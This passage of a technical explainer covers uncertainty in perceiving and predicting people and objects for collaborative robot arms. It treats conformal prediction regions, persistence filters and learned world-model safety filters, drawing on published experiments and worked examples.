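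Deliberate steering also raises a concern about consent. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which draws on a literature review and focus groups, warns that nudging by robots undermines people's ability to make their own decisions, especially when they are unaware of the nudging. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), by contrast, holds that manipulation is not inherently unethical. It distinguishes influence that designers intend, such as a robot built to maximise compliance, from influence that emerges because a model of the user gives too much weight to comfort or agreement.

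Fetching a spoon first seems harmless by either standard, because the person still chooses the meal. Help is harder to call harmless if it changes what the person chooses. For example, a person who had planned to fit the wheels might use a tube instead because the arm delivered it early. Software that doesn't account for the robot's influence would treat that choice as evidence that its guess was right, and would guess with more confidence the next time.

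The paper on critical decision points lists only technical limitations and doesn't discuss these concerns. Its cooking planner also has no term for physical risk. It weighs how useful an action is across recipes against how much the action would reveal, and gives ten times as much weight to the information. In a shared workspace, the most revealing situation might be one where the person has to reach past the robot's arm. The robot could get the same information without moving anything by asking a question, and the person would know that it was trying to find out.

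## How does a robot represent what its sensors leave uncertain?

Goal inference starts from the position of a person's hand, but in a real cell the camera often can't see the whole hand. Suppose someone has left a cardboard box beside the left tray. The person reaches behind it, and the camera sees their elbow, forearm and part of the wrist, but no fingers. The hand could be resting on the bench or hovering over the connectors. The robot arm is at the rack with a tube, and its software must use this partial view to choose between the short path and the detour.

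### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy or blocked observations. If a box hides a person's fingers, several hand positions fit the same image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of similar training data. If the person wears a bulky welding glove and the network trained only on bare hands, it may misjudge a hand in plain view. More training data would help with the glove, but it wouldn't show where the hidden fingers are.

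When the uncertainty is aleatoric, the robot can still use the estimate with a wider margin, and it can wait or look from another angle. Epistemic uncertainty means the margin may be unreliable too, because the network learned to estimate its own errors from the same training data. It is then safer to fall back on a rule that doesn't depend on the network, such as the worst-case separation distance, and to save the images for retraining. Software that merges both kinds of uncertainty into one number can't choose between these responses, so the robot might wait for a better view of a type of glove missing from the training data, which wouldn't reduce the uncertainty.

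### From the image to the body

Zhang and Cui propose building a model of the person from two existing networks. The first, KNOWN, estimates the body from a single image in 11.6 milliseconds. According to *Body Knowledge and Uncertainty Modeling for Monocular 3D Human Body Reconstruction* (2023), which introduced KNOWN, the network trains without 3D data and relies instead on constraints from the literature on the human body.

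KNOWN outputs a probability distribution over the body's pose and shape. It also predicts how noisy the position of each joint in the image is. The software draws sample bodies from the distribution, projects each one onto the image and adds two variances:

total variance = predicted image noise (aleatoric) + variance between the sampled bodies (epistemic)

If the standard deviation at the wrist is 6 pixels for the image noise and 8 pixels for the sampled wrist positions, the total variance is 36 + 64 = 100, so the total standard deviation is 10 pixels. The uncertainty is usually largest at the hands and feet, because errors add up along a limb. A two-degree error at the shoulder shifts the estimated position of a hand 60 cm away by about 2 cm.

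In tests, the aleatoric term was largest for hidden limbs and for poor or wrongly labelled images. The epistemic term was largest for unusual camera angles, extreme poses and severe occlusion. A hand behind a box can therefore raise both terms.

KNOWN also uses the epistemic term in training, where a refinement stage gives more weight to the images with the widest distributions. This cut the average error per joint from 81.3 to 70.3 mm on unfamiliar test images and from 58.1 to 55.9 mm over all test images. On the unfamiliar images, KNOWN is hardly more accurate than SPIN, an older network whose error was 71.0 mm, so its main advantage is that it can flag these images.

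A robot would face larger errors than these, because the test shifts, rotates and rescales each estimated body to fit the true one before measuring the error. KNOWN can't determine how far away the person is, so a depth sensor would have to supply the distance. Its epistemic term is only the spread of the network's predictions. Zhang and Cui acknowledge that the evidence for this term is empirical and that the term isn't derived from uncertainty about the network's weights. KNOWN could still be wrong about the glove while reporting low uncertainty.

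### From the body to a forecast

The second network is PhysMoP, the motion predictor described earlier. It treats the body as a set of linked masses that obey the laws of mechanics:

M q̈ + C = G

Here q lists the joint angles and the body's position, and q̈ is their acceleration. M is the body's inertia, C covers gravity and the effects of the body's own motion, and G covers the forces from muscles and contact. PhysMoP estimates M, C and G from recent movement, solves for the acceleration and uses it to compute the body's next pose. A separate branch predicts the whole movement from patterns in the data, and another network combines the two forecasts.

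Its 2.1 mm error at 80 milliseconds was measured on Human3.6M, a standard collection of recorded movements, where an earlier predictor had an error of 9.6 mm. The physics branch does well at first, but its errors build up, reaching 148.2 mm at one second, compared with 103.3 mm for the data branch.

With a camera instead of motion capture, noise could hurt the physics branch badly. Calculating an acceleration takes at least three successive positions:

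acceleration = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

If each position has an independent error of 1 cm and the camera takes 25 frames a second, the typical error in the acceleration is about 15 m/s². That error alone would shift a forecast 80 milliseconds ahead by about 5 cm. A trained network may smooth out some of the error, but a forecast error near 2.1 mm seems unlikely with an ordinary camera.

Zhang and Cui suggest three ways to feed KNOWN's uncertainty into PhysMoP:

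- **Sampling.** The software draws many possible recent movements from KNOWN's belief, runs PhysMoP on each and uses the spread of the forecasts. For the hand behind the box, the forecasts would fan out.
- **Smoothing.** Frames with a poor view count for less when the software estimates velocity and acceleration.
- **Gating.** If the epistemic term is too high, the software trusts recent accelerations less or switches to the data branch alone.

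Gating is the least convincing of these as a safety measure, because the data branch is also a trained network and could make errors on unfamiliar poses too. Zhang and Cui propose a test of the combined system but report no new experiment, so it is still unknown whether the physics helps when the input comes from a camera.

There is some experimental evidence for a similar warning signal in a motion predictor. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, multiply the predicted aleatoric variance by an epistemic factor:

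κ = 1 + φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ

The list φ contains the features the network computes from the movement, and Λ summarises the features from its training data. κ stays near one for familiar features and grows for unusual ones. On Human3.6M, the 10 percent of cases with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error. But removing them lowered the average error by only about 9 percent, so most of the error was in cases with lower κ. κ also can't detect movements that are unusual in ways the features don't capture.

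### From a forecast to a region

The spread a network predicts can be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects for this using the network's errors on cases it did not train on.

Suppose engineers record people in the cell, run the predictor and measure how far each forecast was from where the hand actually went. They collect 99 errors, sort them and find that the 90th smallest is 12 cm. A sphere with a radius of 12 cm around the next forecast will then contain the hand with a probability of at least 90 percent. This works because, if the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are inside the sphere. For n errors and an accepted miss rate α, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the place to use as

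k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The predictor doesn't have to be good. A bad one just gets a bigger sphere.

High coverage takes a lot of data. With 99 recorded errors, the rule can support at most 99 percent coverage. It needs 999 for 99.9 percent and 9,999 for 99.99 percent, and with fewer the region becomes infinitely large. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames of one reach provide far less information than a thousand separate reaches.

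A fixed radius also gives a visible hand as much margin as a hidden one. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each error by the spread the network predicted for it, then ranking the ratios. If the ratio chosen from that ranking is 4, a visible hand with a predicted spread of 1 cm gets a radius of 4 cm, while the hand behind the box, with a spread of 6 cm, gets 24 cm.

The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. Suppose the hand is visible 90 percent of the time, and the region covers it in 98 percent of those cases but in only 18 percent of the cases where it is hidden. Overall coverage is still 90 percent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each particular case without assumptions about the data. Engineers can calibrate separately for visible and hidden hands, which helps but requires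 enough recordings of hidden hands.

New cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. *Robust Validation* (2020) warns that coverage can fail even if only the inputs change, for instance because someone has moved the camera. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires calibration errors that represent those in deployment, though it doesn't require a correct model. When a robot acts on its forecasts, people may move differently once the arm starts taking detours around them, and recordings from before that change would no longer be representative.

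Even at 99.9 percent coverage, a robot that makes ten predictions a second would have about 36 misses an hour. A miss doesn't always lead to a collision, because the arm may be elsewhere or the hand may have left the predicted region on the side away from the arm. But coverage is an average, so it doesn't show whether the misses come in a row. Thirty-six isolated misses could all be harmless, while 36 consecutive ones would mean that the hand was outside its predicted region for 3.6 seconds.

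### How much smaller the regions get

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes camera images, predicts 13 joints up to 0.4 seconds ahead, and passes conformal regions for them to a safety controller. The paper compares these regions with spheres that grow from the last estimated position at the maximum speed in ISO 13855.

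The first version of the paper reported conformal regions 11 times smaller on average than the constant-speed ones, a figure Zhang and Cui cite. Coverage was similar, at 98.25 percent for the conformal regions and 97.93 percent for the constant-speed ones. The current version raises the coverage target from 99 to 99.99 percent and the assumed speed from 1.6 to 2.0 m/s. It reports a median volume 7.6 times smaller for the conformal regions, but coverage is no longer similar. The radii below are calculated from the median volumes.

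| Method | Joint positions missed, per million | Median volume | Radius | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant maximum speed | 5 | 0.686 m³ | 55 cm | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate thresholds for each joint and time | 160 | 0.090 m³ | 28 cm | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for everything | 1 | 0.413 m³ | 46 cm | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The network's own spread, no conformal step | 6,800 | 0.011 m³ | 14 cm | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

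The regions that are 7.6 times smaller miss 32 times as often as the constant-speed ones. The conformal version with a single threshold misses less often than the constant-speed method, but its median volume is only 1.7 times smaller, and its largest regions are about twice as big. Comparing volumes also overstates the savings, because the arm has to keep a distance, and dividing the volume by 7.6 only halves the radius. That 27 cm reduction is still valuable at a bench where the person is usually within half a metre of the delivery point.

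The last row is the best argument for conformal prediction. Without correction, the true value fell outside the network's own spread 68 times as often as the target allowed.

The version with separate thresholds also fell short of its target, with 160 misses per million instead of 100. The team calibrated it on half of one person's recordings and tested it on another person. They attributed a similar shortfall in the first version to faster movements in the test data. A new worker in a real cell could produce a larger shortfall. The team also removed test movements faster than 2.0 m/s, so the results provide little evidence about sudden lunges.

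Thumm and colleagues distinguish a prediction failure, in which any joint leaves its region, from a dangerous failure, in which the robot touches someone after the software has verified its motion as safe. About 1.3 percent of forecasts failed. The team replayed these forecasts with the person at random places around a simulated arm, and only four of 265 billion placements led to a dangerous failure. From this they calculated the upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just under their target of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million hours.

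That figure depends heavily on how the simulation places people. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to this exposure, 2.5 minutes an hour would push the bound past the target. Someone at an assembly bench could be in the path for much longer. The team also points out that a low failure rate is not enough for certification, because the system has no redundant hardware.

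A separate detector in the chain flags unfamiliar images. When it flags one, the software discards the new pose, substitutes an earlier forecast, and accepts new forecasts only after three good images in a row. Requiring three good images instead of 50 cut interruptions by 24 percent but raised the average error by 1.9 percent. The team did not calibrate the coverage guarantee on reused forecasts.

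The detector removed only two of the 436 failed forecasts. Nearly all the failures therefore happened on input that it classed as familiar, so a detector of this kind can't replace a wide margin. It also took about 45 of the chain's 66 milliseconds, and a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 9 cm in those 45 milliseconds. In tests with a real arm and a single depth camera, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it.

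### From the region to a path

Uncertainty about the hand affects the plan in two ways. It adds to the separation distance, which slows the arm near the box, and a planner can anticipate this slowdown when it chooses a path. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, divide the workspace into small cubes and give each one a probability π that part of a person occupies it. For each cube, the planner calculates the factor λ by which the safety rule would lengthen the movement if someone were there. The occupied cube with the largest factor sets the arm's speed, so the planner sorts the cubes from worst to best and takes the average:

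expected factor = λ₁π₁ + λ₂π₂(1 − π₁) + … + the probability that every cube is empty

Suppose the short path normally takes two seconds and the detour three. On the short path, there is a 30 percent chance that the hidden hand is in a cube that would quadruple the travel time, and a 20 percent chance that it is in one that would double it. The expected factor is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 2.04. The short path would take about 4.1 seconds on average, so the planner chooses the detour. If the hand were clearly visible and far from the tray, the planner would choose the short path.

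The formula treats the cubes as independent, although a hand in one cube is very likely to be in its neighbour too. It also minimises time, so danger affects the choice of path only through the delay it causes. If perception wrongly gives the cubes above the tray a probability of zero, the planner will choose the short path, and the person's safety will depend on the speed limit that applies while the arm is moving.

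### Uncertain symbols

A symbolic planner normally needs a true or false value for `(hand-clear left-tray)`, which discards everything the earlier steps inferred about the hidden hand. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) instead attaches a confidence to each predicate. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the planner schedules an action to gather information, such as looking closer or pushing an obstacle aside.

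Wu and Yu trained their network on about 10,000 simulated tabletop scenes. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false relations and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68 overall and only 0.52 for whether one object was on another. The planner still completed 94, 90 and 88 percent of its runs on three block-stacking tasks, with 50 runs per task. The information-gathering actions raised success rates by 4.7 to 10 percent. Representing which facts were doubtful evidently helped compensate for some of the network's errors.

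None of these scenes contained a person, and the method would need changes before it could work next to one. The planner used a confidence threshold of 0.7, which is reasonable for a block that the robot can pick up again. But if a robot accepted "hand clear" at 70 percent confidence, there could be up to a 30 percent chance that a hand was there. With the costs assumed earlier for the assembly cell, the robot would need more than 99.9 percent confidence to take the short path, and its confidence would have to be accurate at that level. Pushing an obstacle aside to check for a hand behind it would also be unsafe.

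### Objects that may have moved

The robot also has to decide how long to trust what it saw earlier. The connectors were in the left tray half an hour ago, but the box now blocks the view and someone may have taken them. A persistence filter tracks the probability that an object is still where the robot last saw it. In *PreSIST*, Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026) explain that the filter combines a survival curve, which lowers the probability while there is no new data, with a model of how often the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

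Suppose connectors stay in place for two hours on average and are equally likely to move at any moment. After half an hour, the probability that they are still there is e^(−0.25), or 78 percent. What happens next depends on the view:

- If the camera detects them, the probability jumps to nearly 100 percent.
- If the camera has a clear view and doesn't detect them, it falls to about 41 percent, assuming that the detector misses one object in five and rarely reports a false one.
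- If the box blocks the view, the robot has learned nothing, and the probability keeps falling along the survival curve.

The survival curve should differ between objects, since a car at a traffic light will leave much sooner than one in a parking space. Adkins and colleagues use a vision-language model to estimate the curve from the scene. Some changes follow a timetable, as when an office door is open on weekdays and closed at weekends, and *Perpetua* (2025) learns these patterns. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) attaches such estimates to the objects in a scene graph and tests them on three weeks of observations in a laboratory.

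Two objects of the same kind can behave differently. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) describes two mugs that start with the same expected stay of two days. One never moves, while the other moves every second day. A filter that assumes a fixed rate of movement makes the same prediction for both, but the paper's method, HiPer, learns a separate rate for each mug and keeps it when the mug turns up somewhere else. HiPer's probabilities fitted what happened better than the fixed-rate filter's in 116 of 120 simulated sequences. However, the robot's visits in this work are hours to weeks apart, and parts on a busy bench can move within seconds.

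Riedelbauch (2020), in *Dynamic Task Sharing for Flexible Human-Robot Teaming under Partial Workspace Observability*, designed a faster kind of decay for a workbench. The robot's only camera is on its arm, so most of the bench is often out of view. Each remembered object has a certainty that returns to 1 whenever the camera confirms the object and otherwise falls at every step:

new certainty = max(0, old certainty − λ × accessibility × relevance)

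Here λ sets the overall speed of forgetting. Accessibility is 1 for objects within easy reach of a person and falls to 0 for those too far away. Relevance is 1 for parts needed in the next step, 0.5 for parts needed later and 0 for parts no longer needed. The robot would therefore quickly become less certain about connectors beside the person, but remain certain about a finished part. The rule doesn't account for people moving things for reasons unrelated to the task, such as making room for a coffee.

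In simulations of four tasks, a robot that never lost trust in its memory failed in 37 to 51 percent of its attempts, often because the person had already taken the part. When the robot's trust decayed over time, it failed in about 4 to 9 percent. The speed of decay made little difference, and a robot that forgot everything at the first sign of possible interference did about as well. Most of the improvement probably came from looking again before acting, which the robot with unlimited trust never did. Gradual decay increased the robot's share of the work by only about two percentage points.

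These methods need to treat a hand differently from other remembered objects. HiPer deletes an object from its map once the probability that it is still in place falls too low, which makes sense for a mug. If software did the same with the hand behind the box, it would eventually treat the space around the left tray as empty. The region where the hand might be should instead grow until the robot has a clear view again. At speeds up to 2.0 m/s, the hand could be anywhere within half a metre of its last known position after a quarter of a second.

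## How does a learned world model keep a robot out of danger?

Engineers can describe a collision with a hand as a distance that has become too small, even when the camera gives only a rough idea of where the hand is. Other hazards are harder to describe with a simple formula. For example, if the arm in the assembly cell lifts an open, soft bag of screws by the wrong end, the screws could pour out over the person's hands. A learned world model, a neural network trained to predict how a situation will change, can learn from recordings to predict such hazards. A safety filter can then use the predictions to check each planned action and replace those that could lead to harm.

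### Detecting danger before it is visible

In a latent world model such as DayDreamer, an encoder compresses the sensor readings into a latent state. A dynamics network then predicts the next latent state from this state and a candidate action. The software can feed each prediction back into the network with another action to predict several steps ahead without moving the robot, a process researchers call imagination.

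To use the model for safety, engineers add a failure classifier. It gives each latent state a margin, which is positive if the scene is safe and negative if something has gone wrong. The encoder and the dynamics network can learn from unlabelled recordings, but to train the classifier, someone has to mark which images show a failure.

The classifier alone would react too late, because by the time an image shows screws on the bench, they have already spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute a safety value, which is the worst margin to failure that the best available actions can preserve from now on:

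V(z) = min( margin(z), max over actions of V(next z) )

The maximum means the robot takes the safest available action at every step, and the minimum picks out the worst moment along the way. If the value is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure, even if the scene still looks fine.

Suppose the bag of screws has only three states and the robot can lift it slowly or fast. The margins are made up.

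| State | Margin | After a slow lift | After a fast lift | Safety value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright | 1.0 | Upright | Tipping | 1.0 |
| Tipping | 0.4 | Spilled | Spilled | −1.0 |
| Spilled | −1.0 | Spilled | Spilled | −1.0 |

We find the values by starting with each state's margin and applying the formula until nothing changes. "Spilled" stays at −1. Both actions lead from "tipping" to "spilled", so the value of "tipping" drops to min(0.4, −1) = −1. From "upright", a slow lift gives 1 and a fast lift gives −1. The formula takes the better of the two, so "upright" keeps its value of 1.

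The latent safety filter uses these values each time the robot is about to act:

1. The robot's usual policy, or a person steering the arm, proposes an action.
2. The dynamics network predicts the next latent state.
3. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the filter passes the action.
4. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action that leads to the highest value.

If the policy proposes a fast lift from "upright", the predicted state is "tipping". The filter substitutes a slow lift because the value of "tipping" is −1, even though its margin of 0.4 looks safe.

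A real latent state has far too many possible values to list in a table. Nakamura and colleagues used 544 numbers per state in one experiment and nearly 100,000 in another. They therefore trained a network by reinforcement learning to estimate the value, using a slightly different formula that makes the training settle on one answer:

V(z) = (1 − γ) × margin(z) + γ × min( margin(z), max over actions of V(next z) )

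The discount factor γ, which is just below one, can hide distant dangers. Suppose a bag is certain to spill but its margin stays at 0.4 until it does. With γ at 0.9, the value is −0.86 one step before the spill but slightly above zero twelve steps before it. At 15 decisions a second, the filter would treat the bag as safe until less than 0.8 seconds before the spill. With γ at 0.99, it would recognize the danger about eight seconds before the spill. A threshold above zero also helps, and Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.4.

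### What the filters prevented

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car driving toward an obstacle, because the exact safety value can be calculated for this task. From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, the filter's protective actions kept the car safe 240 times, using only images and the car's heading. A version that received the car's true position kept it safe 246 times.

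In the next task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The arm's policy already included a penalty for toppling them. The arm toppled a red block in 36 percent of 50 runs without the filter and in 20 percent with it. Successful lifts rose from 64 to 80 percent. An alternative filter, which estimated the probability of failure, could reduce toppling to 22 percent, but only by leaving 70 percent of the lifts unfinished.

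The team then had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. To produce an unsafe policy, the researchers demonstrated lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one sweet. A well-trained policy did equally well with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter didn't interfere with it.

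Fifteen runs are few, but the reduction is large. However, nobody was at risk in any of these tests. The car and the blocks were simulated, and the only person in the Skittles experiment was an operator who steered the arm remotely in some trials. The filter slowed or overrode the operator's movements when they would have spilled the sweets.

The filter also covers only one kind of failure, so a new rule normally requires new training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid. A network compares the current latent state with the picture, and the margin shrinks as the two become more similar. During training, any recorded image can serve as the picture, so the filter learns to avoid many different outcomes.

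Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table. Again, the only person involved was a remote operator. When given a picture of chocolates in one area, the filter treated that area as off limits. It could also handle an area between those covered by three fixed filters. But it works only for pictures similar to those in the training data, so a photograph of a hand under the gripper would be of little use if that data contained no hands.

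### When imagination goes wrong

The Skittles filter still worked when the team changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with plain and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance but the dynamics network couldn't predict how a stiff bag would move.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain forbidden area. When they had the model predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would allow the car to drive in. Similarly, a model trained on recordings that never showed a gripper closing on a finger might predict an image with the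 finger safely to one side.

Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe. Alongside the world model, they train several small networks to predict the next latent state, each from a different random start. These networks tend to agree where data is plentiful and to disagree where it is scarce, so their disagreement u serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The filter uses a new margin:

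new margin = min( margin(z), κ × (ε − u) )

Here κ is a scaling factor and ε is the highest acceptable disagreement. Once the disagreement u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, and the safety value steers the robot away from the unfamiliar situation as it would from a spill.

The measure has to use the current state and the action together, because a network can turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar-looking prediction, as it did with the jumping car. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the new filter identified 95 percent of unsafe states, compared with 56 percent for a version that checked only whether the latent states looked familiar.

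Seo and colleagues then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Original latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Also avoids high epistemic uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Also avoids high total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

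The last row shows why it helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A filter that also avoided ordinary noise prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

In another test, Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm play Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled the tower, and fewer of them toppled it with the new filter than with the original one. An operator also steered the arm remotely, but nobody worked beside it.

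Conformal prediction sets the limit ε so that the filter seldom flags familiar situations by mistake. A safety engineer would want a limit on how many dangerous situations the filter misses, which this guarantee doesn't provide.

### Learning from wrong predictions

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) give a simulated track a slippery patch where the car travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stays low on the patch because they all predict the training speed, and the car hits an obstacle. Thumm and colleagues used a detector for unfamiliar images that had a similar weakness.

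Cao and Bansal measure the errors directly. After each action, their software compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that value. The filter behaves much as before when predictions are accurate, because the radius is small, and intervenes earlier when they are poor.

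The software adjusts the radius through the share of errors it allows to fall outside:

new allowed share = old allowed share + λ × (target share − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the latest error was outside the radius and 0 otherwise. With the published settings (a target of 20 percent and λ of 0.05), one miss cuts the allowed share from 20 to 16 percent, which widens the radius. Each step without a miss adds one percentage point, so the filter relaxes more slowly than it becomes cautious.

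In the hardware test, an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws under four filters, for 480 runs in total. All the filters rescued many of the failed throws under normal conditions. When the software received out-of-date images, the new filter rescued twice as many as the next best. The experiment did not include a person in the workspace.

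Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method doesn't formally guarantee safety. They prove only a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, there is at least a 75 percent chance that the error does so in no more than 45 percent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The method is also reactive. The radius starts at its maximum, but once it has shrunk, the filter can't respond to a new kind of error until that error has appeared in at least one prediction. At 15 steps a second, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 13 cm in one step.

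### What the latent state leaves out

A filter can't protect anyone from a hazard that is missing from the latent state, which can happen when the sensors don't pick up the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot arm that had to lift a pan before it overheated. The arm failed in 17 of 20 trials when its filter used only an ordinary camera, but always succeeded when the filter also used an infrared camera. The danger was to the pan, and people took part only by steering the arm to collect training data.

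At other times the camera picks up the hazard but the encoder discards it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies this in a simulated maze with no people. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block sits in a different place in each run. The block is visible in the images, but the world model's training didn't reward the encoder for keeping it.

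If two scenes have the same latent state but a push is safe in only one of them, the filter has to allow the push in both or refuse it in both. To measure how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues group similar states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions that share a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 60 of 100 safe pushes share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 60 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell would then have to refuse at least those 60 to block every unsafe push in the data.

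The study compared three ways of producing the latent state. Each filter had a trained classifier that could distinguish more finely than the cells, with a threshold set to accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
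| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder clearly worked best. With it, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while the share of runs that ended with the ball touching a wall or the block fell from 48 to 7 percent. These figures come from one maze and one world model, so they could be quite different for a robot arm.

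The results for block hazards are the main reason for caution in shared workspaces. The ordinary world model's filter met its 2 percent target over all hazards but let through 15 percent of those that the block caused. The same could easily happen with a person's hand, which is visible to the camera but makes no difference to most of the robot's movements, so an encoder could discard it. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate wouldn't notice that the filter was missing more of these hazards.

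### From objects to people

The evidence on latent filters applies best to hazards that the robot causes by itself, such as spilling screws or toppling a rack. Avoiding these hazards protects people nearby without requiring the model to predict what they will do. The evidence applies much less well to collisions with people, because researchers can't injure people to collect examples of failure. They could use a dummy hand, but it wouldn't flinch or reach for something else as a person might.

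The formula for the safety value also assumes that the robot chooses every action. To include a person cautiously, a designer can assume that the person always does the worst possible thing:

V(z) = min( margin(z), max over robot actions of [ min over human actions of V(next z) ] )

If the person could knock over the bag of screws during a slow lift, both lifts could end in a spill, and the value of "upright" would fall from 1 to −1. The filter would then have no safe action left, even though people rarely knock bags over.

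*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) makes the less pessimistic assumption that the person pursues a goal and responds to the robot's plan. The robot can use this, for instance by going for an object first so that the person chooses another, but only while it can still back out safely. This is the closest link between safety values and human reactions, but the team tested it on a simulated person, so it doesn't show whether real people react as the model predicts.

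For *InteRACT*, Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) did record real people beside a real robot arm. Unlike PhysMoP, their model takes the robot's planned movement into account. It uses the last second of both partners' movements and where the robot's gripper is about to go to predict the positions of nine points on the person's upper body over the next second. Because recordings of people with robots are scarce, the team first trained the model on recordings of pairs of people, then on 217 short recordings of a person working beside an arm that someone else steered.

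In all three tasks with the arm, the model predicted people's movements more accurately than versions that ignored the robot's next action. In one task, the person and the robot each reached for one of two objects in a cabinet. If the robot was reaching for the right-hand object, the model could predict that the person would take the left-hand one.

These results measure only prediction error, since no planner used the forecasts. The recordings also followed a pattern in which the person waited if the robot reached for the nearer object. A planner that relied on these recordings could plan as if people always give way, and send the arm towards someone who doesn't. Kedia and colleagues warn that prediction errors could cause collisions and recommend separate safety mechanisms.

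A more recent model has a related weakness. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that using information about the robot improved the model's forecasts, but that errors remained higher for some collision-related actions with abrupt changes of movement. A safety filter would most need accurate forecasts in those cases.

Work on mobile robots has also used a world model's predictions to choose actions. *NavThinker* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a latent world model to predict what will happen if the robot goes forward, turns left, turns right or stops. The robot's policy receives all four predictions before it chooses an action. During training, the policy also loses reward for actions that the model predicts will bring the robot too close to people.

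In simulations of buildings with pedestrians, the four predictions cut the rate of collisions with people from 47.3 to 39.2 percent and raised the success rate from 43.4 to 55.9 percent. The change to the reward raised success to 59.5 percent but hardly affected collisions. ORCA, a hand-written avoidance rule, had almost the same collision rate, 39.8 percent, but succeeded only 37.4 percent of the time. Compared with this rule, the learned model made the robot much more successful but barely safer. Hu and colleagues also demonstrated a real four-legged robot walking around a group of people to its goal, but they give no collision rate for it.

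Some designers now build world models that predict only what matters for safety, which could reduce the risk that the latent state omits a hand or a pedestrian. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026) uses one network to predict how nearby people and other agents will move after each candidate action and another to predict the layout of the scene. It doesn't predict the full camera image.

Combining such a model with a safety filter creates another problem, because the filter may change the action on which the model based its prediction. Suppose the model predicts that the person will pull their hand back if the arm advances quickly. The filter then slows the arm, so the person leaves their hand where it is. *CARE* (2026), which concerns robots that carry objects under a person's guidance, addresses this by tying the predicted reaction to the command the robot will execute. In the assembly cell,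 the software would have to predict the person's reaction again whenever the filter changed the arm's movement, and check that the new movement was still safe.

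## What protects the person when the prediction is wrong?

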